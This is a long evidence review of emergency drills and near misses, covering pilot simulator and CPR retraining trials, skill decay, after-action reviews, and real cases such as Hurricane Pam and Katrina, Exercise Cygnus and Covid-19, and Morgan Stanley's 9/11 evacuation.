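Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin argue that the effect of a near miss depends on what people notice about it. Suppose a storm brings down a large tree, which lands a metre from a house. The owner might see a disaster that did not happen and conclude that the house is safe. She might instead see a disaster that almost happened, because a slightly different wind would have put the tree through the roof. Seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not happen makes people take more risks, while seeing it as one that almost happened counteracts this and encourages them to prepare. Tinsley and colleagues found this pattern in decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling, among people with different levels of expertise. This difference in what people notice may explain why near misses made players more careful in the village game but slightly less careful in Meyer's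 hurricane game.

Most of these experiments used written scenarios, and real evacuations do not always follow the same pattern. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran approached later that season. Dillon reports in *Close encounters* that the geographers Dow and Cutter looked for people who ignored the second warning because the first had been a false alarm, and found no evidence of this effect. People who have made the effort to evacuate may take a threat more seriously than people who only read about one, but this evidence comes from a single pair of storms.

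An after-action review could use the difference between the two ways of thinking. If a team gets through a drill only because someone happened to be at her desk, the facilitator can ask what would have happened if she had been at lunch. Better still, the team could run the drill again without her.

### Near misses inside organisations

People often fail to recognise near misses, and organisations cannot learn from those that nobody reports. According to *BYU News' What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study of NASA found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety more relative to goals such as efficiency, and when the project seemed more important. The US Defense Department commissioned *CNA's Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) to find out how to improve its own reporting.

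Airlines have long collected reports of near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airline data from 1990 to 2007. According to *Claims Journal*'s "Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed" (2015), they found that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents, but seemed to miss the chance to learn from other kinds. This is troubling for anyone who prepares for rare disasters, because the most useful warnings may concern a kind of accident that has never happened.

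The airline study is observational, and near-miss reports may rise either because flying has become more dangerous or because crews have become more willing to speak up. An airline with diligent crews might therefore report more near misses and later have fewer accidents, even if it learned nothing from the reports. The definition of a near miss also affects what gets counted. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, as quoted by the Georgetown McDonough School of Business, covers any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". That includes cases in which a crew's skill prevented the accident, whereas Madsen and his colleagues were interested in accidents avoided by luck.

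*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes more generally how organisations learn when they have almost no history to learn from. They can study a single event in more detail and from several points of view, or treat near misses and imagined events as further cases. A drill is one such imagined event. Organisations can learn far more from a single accident this way than by counting it as one case, but they may also build a convincing story around a fluke. March and his colleagues observe that whenever a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a danger and that pilots can avoid them. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much organisations learn this way.

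### Learning from accidents and forgetting them

Rocket launches give researchers more to measure, because each one clearly succeeds or fails and there have been enough failures to count. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launched satellites and other spacecraft into orbit. They found that better later performance was more strongly associated with past failures than with past successes, and that the benefit of failures faded more slowly.

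The failures were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence of cause than Cai and Song's card experiment. An organisation that has had an unusually bad run will probably do better afterwards even if it changes nothing, because its luck returns to normal. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but they are not a substitute for random assignment. A failed launch also brings an investigation, new money and pressure from customers, any of which might improve the next rocket. The finding therefore doesn't show that a simulated failure, which brings none of these, would have the same effect.

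Organisations can also forget what they learned from an accident. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, describe a cycle in which drug companies focus on safety after a serious error and later drift back to other goals. The cycle resembles the rise and decline in flood insurance, although a company's reasons may be different. Staff leave, budgets shrink, and a long period without errors makes further spending on safety hard to justify.

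Some lessons should last longer than others. If engineers redesign a valve after a failed launch, the new valve will keep working after everyone who remembers the explosion has retired. A decision to be more careful lasts only if someone keeps renewing it, as a homeowner renews a flood policy. Lasting design changes may be one reason the benefit of rocket failures persists, though Madsen and Desai's results do not establish this. The difference suggests checking a year after a drill which changes are still in place.

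## Controlled studies of drills in aviation, medicine and emergency services

Pilots, nurses and midwives have long practised responding to emergencies on simulators, and researchers have run controlled experiments on how they practise. These experiments give firmer evidence on replays than the hurricane and earthquake games did, because many randomly assigned people to different amounts or kinds of practice. Their main weakness is that nearly all end with another simulator test, often on the same task people had practised.

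### Emergencies that don't follow the script

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots responded correctly to every emergency when it occurred as it had in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies occurred in ways they had not seen before.

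Each pilot faced both kinds of emergency, so differences in skill between pilots cannot explain the gap. But the unfamiliar versions may have been harder for reasons other than their unfamiliarity, and the experiment did not test whether another kind of training would have helped. Geven attributes the gap to ordinary drills, which never let pilots practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take.

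If he is right, a drill score can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew recognises an emergency half the time and responds correctly to 80% of the emergencies it recognises. It would succeed 40% of the time in real flight but score 80% in a drill where the instructor announces the emergency. More practice on the same script might raise the drill score to 95%, but real success would rise only to about 48%. If the crew instead learned to recognise the emergency 75% of the time, real success would rise to 60% while the drill score stayed at 80%.

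Surprise can also disrupt a response that pilots know well. In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, researchers briefed airline pilots on how to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one scenario, fewer than a quarter of the pilots strictly followed the procedure. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. Kolisch, a speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, uses the word "choreography" to describe the usual scripted practice for an approaching stall.

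Dutch researchers tested a remedy on 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Both groups of ten flew 14 short practice runs, about 30 minutes in total, in which an engine or the rudder failed. The control group learned beforehand what would fail and how to respond, then repeated each kind of run several times in a row. The other group knew only that something would fail. They got an explanation after their first attempt and then tried again. The type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing.

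Soon after practice, all the pilots took off from an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised controlling the aircraft with uneven thrust, but not landing it that way. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four control pilots lost control in the air. With so few pilots, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 86 percentage points, but even a 27-point gap would be large enough to matter.

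During practice, the pilots who later did better took longer to identify some of the failures, because they had not been told what was coming. An instructor who judged the two courses by performance in practice would have chosen the less effective one.

The assignment was not fully random, because the researchers moved three experienced pilots into the control group to balance the groups. They also did not test anyone weeks later. And they changed several things at once, so the benefit might have come from the surprise, the variety, or trying first and hearing the explanation afterwards.

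The researchers also tested both groups on a surprise unrelated to their practice, a false airspeed reading, and found no significant difference between them. Varied practice therefore seems to have helped pilots with a new version of a problem they had practised, but there is no sign that it made them better at emergencies in general. Drill organisers should probably vary the details of the emergencies that matter most, and not expect the skill to carry over to unrelated ones.

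Training people to handle surprise might help them in a wider range of emergencies. Gillen trained airline crews to manage the moments after a startle, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that they performed equally well in two different scenarios. Gillen has called for research on whether the training lasts. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) explain that general skills of this kind would be valuable because modern aircraft can fail in too many ways for anyone to write a checklist for each, let alone rehearse it.

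### How often to practise

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) means pressing on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped and blowing air into the lungs. It is convenient for studying how often people need to practise, because a manikin with sensors can score every compression. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2018), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 167 people took the final test and were rated excellent if at least 90% of their compressions over two minutes had the right depth, rate and release.

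Sullivan and colleagues ran a similar trial with nurses, who practised for 15 minutes at a time in their own workplace. They measured how long the nurses took to start compressions and to give an electric shock in a simulated cardiac arrest. Yeung, Djarv and colleagues (2020), in *Spaced Versus Massed Learning in Resuscitation Training (EIT #1601)*, review both trials and 15 other studies.

| Practice | Excellent CPR after a year (Anderson) | Median time to first compression (Sullivan) | Median time to shock (Sullivan) |
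|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 58% | – | – |
| Every 2 months | – | 13 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Every 3 months | 26% | 14 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Every 6 months | 21% | 21 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Once a year | 15% | – | – |
| Standard course only | – | 33 seconds | 157 seconds |

Monthly practice looks far better than any other schedule in Anderson's trial, but dropout may have exaggerated its advantage. The final results include only 26 people from the monthly group, compared with 46 to 48 from each of the others, and Yeung and colleagues note that the monthly group had the highest dropout rate. If another 22 people had stayed to the end and all of them had fallen short, the monthly figure would have been 31%, not much above the 26% for quarterly practice. The differences among the other three groups could easily be due to chance.

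In Sullivan's trial, practising every three months, which takes each nurse an hour a year, produced most of the gain. Practising every two months takes another half hour a year, and nurses who did so started compressions only one second sooner and delivered the shock only six seconds sooner.

In these trials, people who practised more often also practised more in total, and more recently before the test. The trials therefore show that frequent refreshers work, but not that spreading out a fixed amount of training does. Patocka and colleagues tested the effect of spacing directly by giving ambulance staff the same course in children's resuscitation either on two consecutive days or in four weekly sessions. Three months later, the weekly group was better at ventilating a patient with a bag and mask and at putting a needle into bone to give drugs. The groups were about equally good at chest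 compressions. On a 33-question knowledge test, scores fell significantly only in the two-day group, but that group had started higher, and both ended at almost the same score, 29.6 and 29.7.

Another trial, described in *Spaced Digital Education for Health Professionals*, also found no difference between spaced and concentrated simulation training in what people knew after 3 or 12 months. The advantage of spacing seems to depend on what people are learning.

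### Four sessions of the same drill

*Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020) comes close to a direct test of replays for a practical skill. The researchers randomly assigned 475 nursing students at ten US schools to four sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart, and 396 finished. Each session began with a test without feedback, so the scores measure what students still remembered from the session before. The table gives the scores for ventilation (blowing in air), out of 100.

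| Gap between sessions | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 18 | 70 | 86 | 88 |
| One week | 16 | 62 | 79 | 85 |
| One month | 18 | 53 | 68 | 78 |
| Three months | 23 | 44 | 61 | 68 |

The pass mark on the CPR test was 75. All the students already held a certificate in basic life support, but their average score on the first test was far below that mark. One session helped every group a great deal, but no group was at the pass mark when the next session began. Students who trained every three months still averaged below it after three sessions. One session therefore taught too little of this skill, and repeating it clearly improved performance. This is much more encouraging than the result from the subway game, where ten episodes did not reduce the number of trapped trains. The CPR students were learning a fixed technique from exact feedback,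 which is probably easier than learning when to take a risk.

Oermann and colleagues suggest that beginners may do best to practise on consecutive days or weeks. Their trial does not show that students trained this way remember more in the long run, because the daily group took its last test one day after practising and the quarterly group took its last test about three months after. Testing everyone again after the same delay would have been more informative. It may make sense to hold the first few drills close together and then spread out the refreshers, but the trial did not test that schedule.

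Some trials find that the interval between practice sessions makes no difference. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, assigned Brazilian medical students to practise every three or every six months. Six months later, the median score was 98% in both groups. But only 43 students took part in the final comparison, and the trial was designed to detect only a large difference. The researchers also counted each student's best score out of three attempts, although a patient would get the first attempt, and the manikin showed the students how they were doing. Almost everyone scored well, which left little room for one group to do better.

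In the same trial, Silva and colleagues estimate that, for 500 students a year, practice on a manikin with built-in feedback costs $18 per student once the hospital owns the equipment, compared with $27 for a traditional session with an instructor. Staff time and dropout are likely to limit how often people can practise a drill like this more than money does. Money is likely to matter more for a drill that takes senior staff away from their work for two days.

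Even a short refresher can help people who don't work in medicine. Nishiyama and colleagues gave members of the public a 45-minute video-based CPR course, and gave some of them a 15-minute refresher six months later. In a two-minute test at the end of the year, people who had taken the refresher gave an average of 69 correct chest compressions, compared with 36 for those who had not, but they did not start significantly sooner.

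### How fast skills fade

Skill decay, the loss of a trained skill during a period without practice, limits what an annual drill can achieve. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. Immediately after training, people had lost almost none of their skill. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training.

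Tatel and Ackerman, in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used far more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. They estimate that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. An organiser who only times a drill may therefore miss early decay, because people can start making mistakes while they are still fast.

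The estimate for accuracy allows a rough comparison of refresher schedules. Suppose the gain fades in a straight line until it is gone after 13 months, and each refresher restores it completely. Because an emergency could come at any time, schedules can be compared by how much of the gain people have on an average day. They have about 54% of it with a refresher every year, 77% with one every six months, 88% with one every three months and 96% with one every month. Moving from yearly to half-yearly practice adds more than all the later steps combined. European guidelines recommend resuscitation training every two years, according to *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality*. Under the same assumptions, people on that schedule would spend nearly half their time with no gain left.

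Individual skills can fade much faster or slower than the average. Mokhtari Nori, Saghafinia and colleagues (2012), in *CPR Training for Nurses*, followed 112 nurses whose average score rose from 10.7 to 17.8 out of 20 after a four-hour course. Ten weeks later it had fallen to 15.3, a loss of more than a third of the gain. The study had no comparison group, but a decline that steep would be hard to explain away even with one.

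Tatel and Ackerman's figures also apply only to skills that involve movement. An earlier version of the work, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), excludes tasks such as reciting the steps of a procedure. That leaves out most of what people do in a tabletop exercise. Arthur and colleagues included mental tasks and found that people lost skill at them faster than at physical ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) found a similar pattern among airline pilots who relied on automation. They kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but keeping the mental skills of manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they followed what the automation was doing. Decision-making may therefore need refreshing at least as often as CPR. However, 88% of the results Arthur and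 colleagues analysed came from laboratories, where the tasks often meant little to participants, and they also found that people forget artificial tasks faster than natural ones.

People also remember a skill longer if they keep practising after they first get it right, which psychologists call overlearning. In their review of earlier work, Arthur and colleagues describe it as apparently the most important influence on skill retention. Many drills stop at the first success. Running the drill twice more on the same day would be an easy way to slow the loss of skill, though a team would do better to vary those extra runs than to repeat the same script.

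### Reviewing the drill afterwards

The evidence for after-action reviews is unusually strong. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that reviews improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or about 25%, over a control condition. An effect of that size would put the average person who had a review ahead of about 75% of those who had none. Keiser and Arthur (2021) later analyzed 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

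The similar results of the two analyses are reassuring, but the analyses share some studies, so they are not independent confirmations. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar effects for teams and individuals, and in simulated and real settings. Reviews worked better when the discussion and the test covered the same thing. A team that wants to coordinate better should therefore discuss its coordination and leave individual mistakes for a separate discussion.

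Neither average measures how long the benefit lasts. Thommes and colleagues' 2023 trial tested members of the public six months after they learned basic life support. People whose course included structured reflection on their own performance had better skills than people who took the standard course. Lee (2026) included this trial in a review of 20 studies, *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, and had some concerns about bias in it.

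A review after a drill is also different from feedback during it. The median score of Silva and colleagues' students rose from 60% to 95% when they first used a manikin that displayed their performance. They were scored with the display on, and a team might not have one in an emergency. The test was fair for the hospital in that trial, which uses such a device on real patients. But if a facilitator prompts a team throughout every drill, the drills don't show whether it can respond without prompts.

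The Dutch pilots who did well in the surprise test had practised with something close to an after-action review. They attempted each kind of failure without knowing what it was, were told what had happened, and flew another version straight away. Most organisational drills leave out the second attempt. Participants in the asteroid exercise, for example, did not get to try again. An organiser with a full day could split it into a shorter scenario, a review, and a second scenario that requires the same lesson in a different form. The evidence for each part is good enough to justify trying this, although no trial described here compared it with a single long scenario.

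### What happens to real patients

Training that improves scores on a manikin is useful only if it also helps patients. Yeung and colleagues found no studies that compared spaced with concentrated training by how well staff performed real resuscitations, or by how many patients survived without serious brain damage. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome and made only a weak recommendation in favour of spaced training.

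In one observational study, by Mduma and colleagues, hospital staff practised reviving newborn babies for three to five minutes every week. Deaths in the first 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000 births, or roughly 19 fewer deaths among the about 4,800 births in the later period. Staff also stimulated and suctioned slightly more babies, as expected from the training. But the study compared one period with another, so other improvements at the hospital could also have reduced deaths.

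The best-known evidence comes from maternity care. In shoulder dystocia, a baby's shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pelvis after the head is out, and pulling too hard can damage the nerves to the arm. A hospital in Bristol, England, began training all its maternity staff every year to handle this, using a manikin for practice. *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott et al., 2008) compared four years before the training with four years after. Injuries fell from 30 in 324 cases (9.3%) to 6 in 262 (2.3%). A follow-up by Crofts and colleagues covered 562 more cases, about a decade after the training began, and found no permanent nerve injuries.

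A before-and-after comparison at a single hospital with enthusiastic staff can easily exaggerate the benefit of training. Still, the improvement lasted for years, and staff became far more likely to use the recommended manoeuvre, which is how the training was meant to improve outcomes.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Fransen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 24 Dutch maternity units to one day of team training in a simulation centre or to no extra training. The training made no difference to the trial's main measure, a set of serious complications that affected about 2% of women or babies in each group over the next year. A trial in 12 Scottish maternity units, which used a course developed in Bristol, found no clear reduction in the number of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth.

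The Dutch trial did find far fewer injuries from shoulder dystocia in the trained units. The trial measured several separate outcomes, so this result could be due to chance, but the Bristol hospital had the same benefit. Drills may prevent the particular harm that people rehearse and do little about the rest, in which case a broad measure of complications would hide the effect. Trained units also used invasive treatment for severe bleeding more often. Staff may have recognised the danger sooner or they may have overreacted, and we can't determine which from the trial.

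The Bristol staff trained every year and the Dutch staff trained once, but that may not be why their results differed. The hospitals, courses and outcomes were different too, and nobody has randomly assigned maternity units to one day of training or to several.

Researchers can study shoulder dystocia this way because it is not very rare. The Bristol hospital had about 80 cases a year. If a drill halved the rate of harm in an emergency, from 10% of cases to 5%, a trial would need about 430 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an emergency that occurs in 2% of births, each group would need about 22,000 births, which a few large hospitals could supply. For malignant hyperthermia, which occurs in one in 50,000 anaesthetised adults, each group would need about 22 million patients. Simulator tests are therefore likely to remain the only controlled evidence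 on drills for the rarest disasters, so it is more important that they resemble the real thing.

### Drills that measure only confidence

Many evaluations ask participants what they gained from an exercise, without testing them in a simulator. Skryabina and colleagues (2017), in *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, reviewed research on exercises for health emergencies and found that it relied heavily on such self-reports. The feedback forms from the asteroid exercise are a typical example.

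Recent training for the public has the same problem. In *Enhancing flood evacuation behaviour through Serious Disaster Game (SDG)*, Aksa, Ashar and Siswanto (2026) had 45 students in a flood-prone Indonesian city play a game about preparing for a flood, escaping it and cleaning up. The students' average knowledge score rose from 5.6 to 10.3 out of 12. But the study had no control group, the researchers report no later test, and the questions covered much the same actions the game had just told players to take. The researchers conclude that the game improves behaviour during an evacuation, but they did not observe that behaviour.

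The students' confidence also rose, including in things they had not practised. Before playing, they gave an average rating of 2.8 out of 5 to the statement that they could cope if the exit were blocked and the water kept them from opening the doors. Afterwards, the average was 4.3, although none of the tasks the researchers describe involves a blocked exit. Such confidence could be dangerous if it leads someone to stay in a flooding building.

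Training can also improve skill without improving knowledge, or knowledge without skill, so a written test is a poor substitute for a practical one. In a trial by Bender and colleagues, some staff took a refresher nine months after a course in reviving newborns. Six months after the refresher, they outscored the others on procedures in a simulation, by 71.6 to 64.4 out of 107, and worked better as a team, but their knowledge scores were no different. O'Donnell and colleagues found the reverse among 100 nursing students, whose refreshers improved what they knew about CPR but not how well they did it six months later. Attendance is an even weaker measure, since the review *Hospital nurses' knowledge of adult cardiopulmonary resuscitation* found that groups of nurses with high levels of previous training did not always have adequate knowledge.

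Frightening people does not guarantee that they will act. Mori, Yamazaki and Haruna (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness–Action Gap in Disaster Preparedness*, interviewed 12 nursing students in Japan who had spent about 30 minutes in virtual floods and landslides. Several described fear and helplessness. They felt more aware of the danger, but one said they had thought about preparing an emergency kit and still had not done it. Others said that hearing about disasters repeatedly made them feel less urgency. A sample of 12 volunteers is too small to establish how common these reactions are, but the interviews show that a drill can cause distress without leading to much preparation.

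Better measures need not cost much. The Indonesian researchers could have had half the students play the game at first, then a month later asked all of them to find a safe route out of an unfamiliar building with one exit locked. The other half could have played after that test. Hospitals could record how staff handle their first attempt in an unannounced drill, before anyone coaches them. Either test would probably produce lower scores than a questionnaire given on the day of training, which organisers who have to justify a budget may not welcome.

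## Exercises that were followed by the real disaster

Most organisers never find out whether a drill would have helped, because the disaster doesn't come. In a few cases, something close to the rehearsed disaster has struck within a few years, providing a rough test that no simulator can. This mostly tests follow-up, because large exercises produce long lists of things to fix and the disaster shows how many of them had been fixed.

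### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 officials spent eight days working through an imaginary hurricane called Pam that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. In *Hurricane Pam*, the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2006) traced what happened between the exercise and Katrina.

The project began after Hurricane Georges, which was heading for Louisiana in September 1998, turned away at the last moment. State planners took this as a warning and met the following year to work out what the storm would have done. They asked FEMA for money in August 2000 but did not get enough for an exercise until 2004, when they had six weeks to prepare. Exercises normally test a plan that has already been written, but with so little time, the planners used this one to write the plan.

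FEMA found the first proposal too expensive, so state officials cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the committee that the state already had evacuation plans, but that hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath. In Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins is quoted as saying that the original idea was a storm that breached the levees, but that planners settled for a milder one.

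Within two weeks of the exercise, a contractor had turned the notes into a 120-page draft plan, but then the work stalled. FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. When officials met to discuss transport in late July 2005, a month before Katrina struck, they judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% done. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers.

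| Part of the plan | State of planning when Katrina struck | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuing people to dry ground | In the draft plan | Crews rescued thousands |
| Buses to take them onward | Numbers agreed, no buses arranged | Many waited for days |
| Medical triage areas | Refined the week before | Rescuers used two of the three planned areas |
| Distributing supplies | "Complete", according to participants | Some rescued people had no food or water |
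| Emptying flooded hospitals | Problem foreseen, no solution | Patients still in hospital with no plan to move them |

The buses were the clearest failure. Rescue crews could adopt a new way of working from a draft, but somebody had to book the buses in advance because nobody could find 1,200 drivers at the last minute. The asteroid exercise had the same gap between knowing what to do and paying for it in advance.

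Ignorance of the danger was not the problem. Two days before landfall, FEMA's own briefing slides predicted that Katrina would be worse than Pam.

The Pam scenario had 67,000 deaths, while the committee's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, puts the real toll at more than 1,500. This gap mostly shows how uncertain the forecasts were, so it is a poor measure of the lives the exercise saved. A FEMA document from 2001 had suggested 5,000 deaths in the city from a similar storm, and the Pam figure was about 13 times that.

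Better evidence comes from how officials used the draft. On the night of 28 August, staff at the federal coordination centre read through it and found tasks assigned to federal agencies that nobody had started. FEMA also placed the contractor's planners in the response centres to remind people what they had agreed. The contractor's president told the Senate that Pam had saved lives, and FEMA's former head of response thought things would have gone worse without it. Both had reasons to defend the project. But the Senate committee, though highly critical of the response, also concluded that the exercise had improved it.

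### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government, the health service, local agencies and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British simulation of an influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes what followed.

The organisers recorded 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. When a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, nobody mentioned that conclusion. The ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to work on the lessons, with a deadline of early 2018. The ministerial committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, when Covid-19 was already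 spreading in China.

By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons remained incomplete. A government analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gives a slightly more favourable breakdown, with eight lessons fully addressed, six partly addressed and eight still in progress. Officials had finished a draft emergency bill and some work on managing large numbers of deaths, but not the planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, which had come up in one exercise after another.

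Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. The Inquiry accepts that it caused delay but points out that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. A senior official had warned about a lack of resources in August 2017, before Yellowhammer took priority.

The Inquiry believes Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on the lessons of its past exercises. That is plausible for care homes, since one lesson from Cygnus concerned the support that social care would need if hospitals moved patients there. But the lessons had less to do with stopping the virus. Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, so participants had no chance to practise containment, and no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

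This gap proved harmful. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government 'effectively blind' during pandemic*, the Inquiry's later report on testing found that scientists had a working test by mid-January 2020, but Britain went several months without a system of widespread testing, tracing or isolation. Officials could have acted on all 22 Cygnus lessons and still lacked such a system.

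A smaller exercise resembled the real event more closely. In February 2016, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and listed 12 follow-up actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing paper or the comparison. England's Local Government Association did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

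After going through the real outbreak, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of laboratories that could quickly expand testing. Britain had only discussed such an outbreak in a drill. The comparison suggests that a real disaster can get preparations funded when a drill does not, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

Cygnus also offers evidence on whether repeating an exercise helps. British officials held a series of exercises on infectious disease between 2003 and 2016. The problems identified in 2003 already included contact tracing, protective equipment, extra hospital capacity and care homes, and most of them recurred in later exercises. The nursing students who repeated a CPR drill improved because each student retained the skill between sessions. But a government that hires no one and buys nothing between exercises has the same weaknesses the next time, and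 it may also have new staff who never saw the last report. The Inquiry lists this loss of institutional memory among the causes of inaction. Drug companies showed the same kind of organisational forgetting.

### The evacuation of Morgan Stanley

The bank Morgan Stanley is often cited as proof that drills save lives. After a truck bomb exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993, Rick Rescorla, the firm's head of security there, recommended moving out of the building. The firm stayed, but Rescorla made employees practise walking down the stairs. On 11 September 2001, a plane hit the North Tower, and an announcement in the South Tower told people to stay at their desks. Rescorla ignored it and sent everyone down. About 2,700 Morgan Stanley employees worked in the South Tower, and all but about 13 of the firm's staff survived. Rescorla died after going back to look for stragglers.

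The rehearsal fitted the event unusually well because the right response to an airliner crash was the same as for a bomb or a fire, though nobody had practised for a crash. The drill also needed no further spending, because the stairs were already there.

But the survival rate is weaker evidence for the drills than it seems, because all of Morgan Stanley's offices were below the impact floors. The second plane hit the South Tower between floors 77 and 85, and the firm's highest floor was the 74th. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which investigated the collapse, found in 2005 that more than 99% of people below the impact floors in the two towers survived, and most of them worked for other firms. At a death rate of just under 1%, Morgan Stanley would have lost up to about 27 people. It actually lost about 0.5% of its people, but the difference is too small to separate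 the effect of the drills from luck and the location of its offices. Other tenants had fire drills too, so these figures don't compare people who had drilled with people who hadn't.

The drills could still have mattered. Employees who left promptly freed the stairs for others. The towers were far from full that morning, and if they had been full or had fallen sooner, a few minutes might have decided who got out. The case is good evidence that people followed the rehearsed response under extreme stress, but we can infer little from it about how many would have died without that response.

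### Plans that mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke argues that so many plans come to nothing because organisations often write them for disasters they have neither the knowledge nor the experience to control, such as evacuating cities in a nuclear war or cleaning up a huge oil spill at sea. Planners make the task look manageable by comparing it to a familiar one. For example, they treat fleeing a nuclear attack as a larger version of fleeing a hurricane. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents" because their main effect is to persuade the public, and often the planners themselves, that somebody is in control.

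Matt Hancock's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry closely fits this argument. Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had learned about Cygnus and the board following it up, and said, "I found that reassuring." Four months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year.

The exercises themselves fit Clarke's warning less well, because neither was reassuring. The Cygnus report told ministers that the country was not ready, and the Pam scenario had tens of thousands of deaths and overwhelmed local agencies. In Britain, the reassurance came from the process set up afterwards, which let busy people believe that somebody else was dealing with the problems. This makes Clarke's warning more useful to anyone who runs drills, because even an honest and alarming exercise can end up reassuring people.

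Defenders of planning reply that preparation helps even when the scenario is wrong, because people get to know each other and build up resources they can use elsewhere. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19. To prepare for an emergency unrelated to a virus, the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, learned more about its supply chains and increased its stocks of critical medicines. Dowden had been responsible for some of this work. It also delayed pandemic planning, so its net effect is unclear. But it is easy to believe that the extra staff and medicines helped, because they are useful in almost any crisis.

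Clarke and the defenders can both be right, because they are talking about different results of planning. Planning can provide staff, supplies and working relationships that help in a disaster nobody foresaw. It can also produce a document that is little help even in the disaster it describes, because it relies on buses that nobody has booked.

### Discussed but never written down

Some organisations don't even produce a document. For *Over-reliant and underprepared*, Connor, Crooks and Shandler (2026) interviewed eight senior officials from American fire, ambulance and emergency management agencies. They asked each official to respond to a hypothetical terrorist attack in which the attackers also made false reports to draw crews away, flooded the 911 system with bogus calls and jammed radios.

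All eight agencies had some backup for losing their technology, such as taking calls with pen and paper. Four had discussed a worst case, but only two had written formal procedures as a result. One official described colleagues who said they would "get through it", and wondered what would happen if those colleagues were away that day. Another said that an agency handling 35,000 calls a year finds it hard to take on a large extra project. Only one agency had trained for losing its technology during an incident.

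Staff can also lose the ability to use a backup procedure without anyone noticing. When ransomware disabled one agency's dispatch system, dispatchers had to go back to paper. The paper procedure still existed, but the people who knew how to use it had retired, and probably none of the current dispatchers had ever worked that way.

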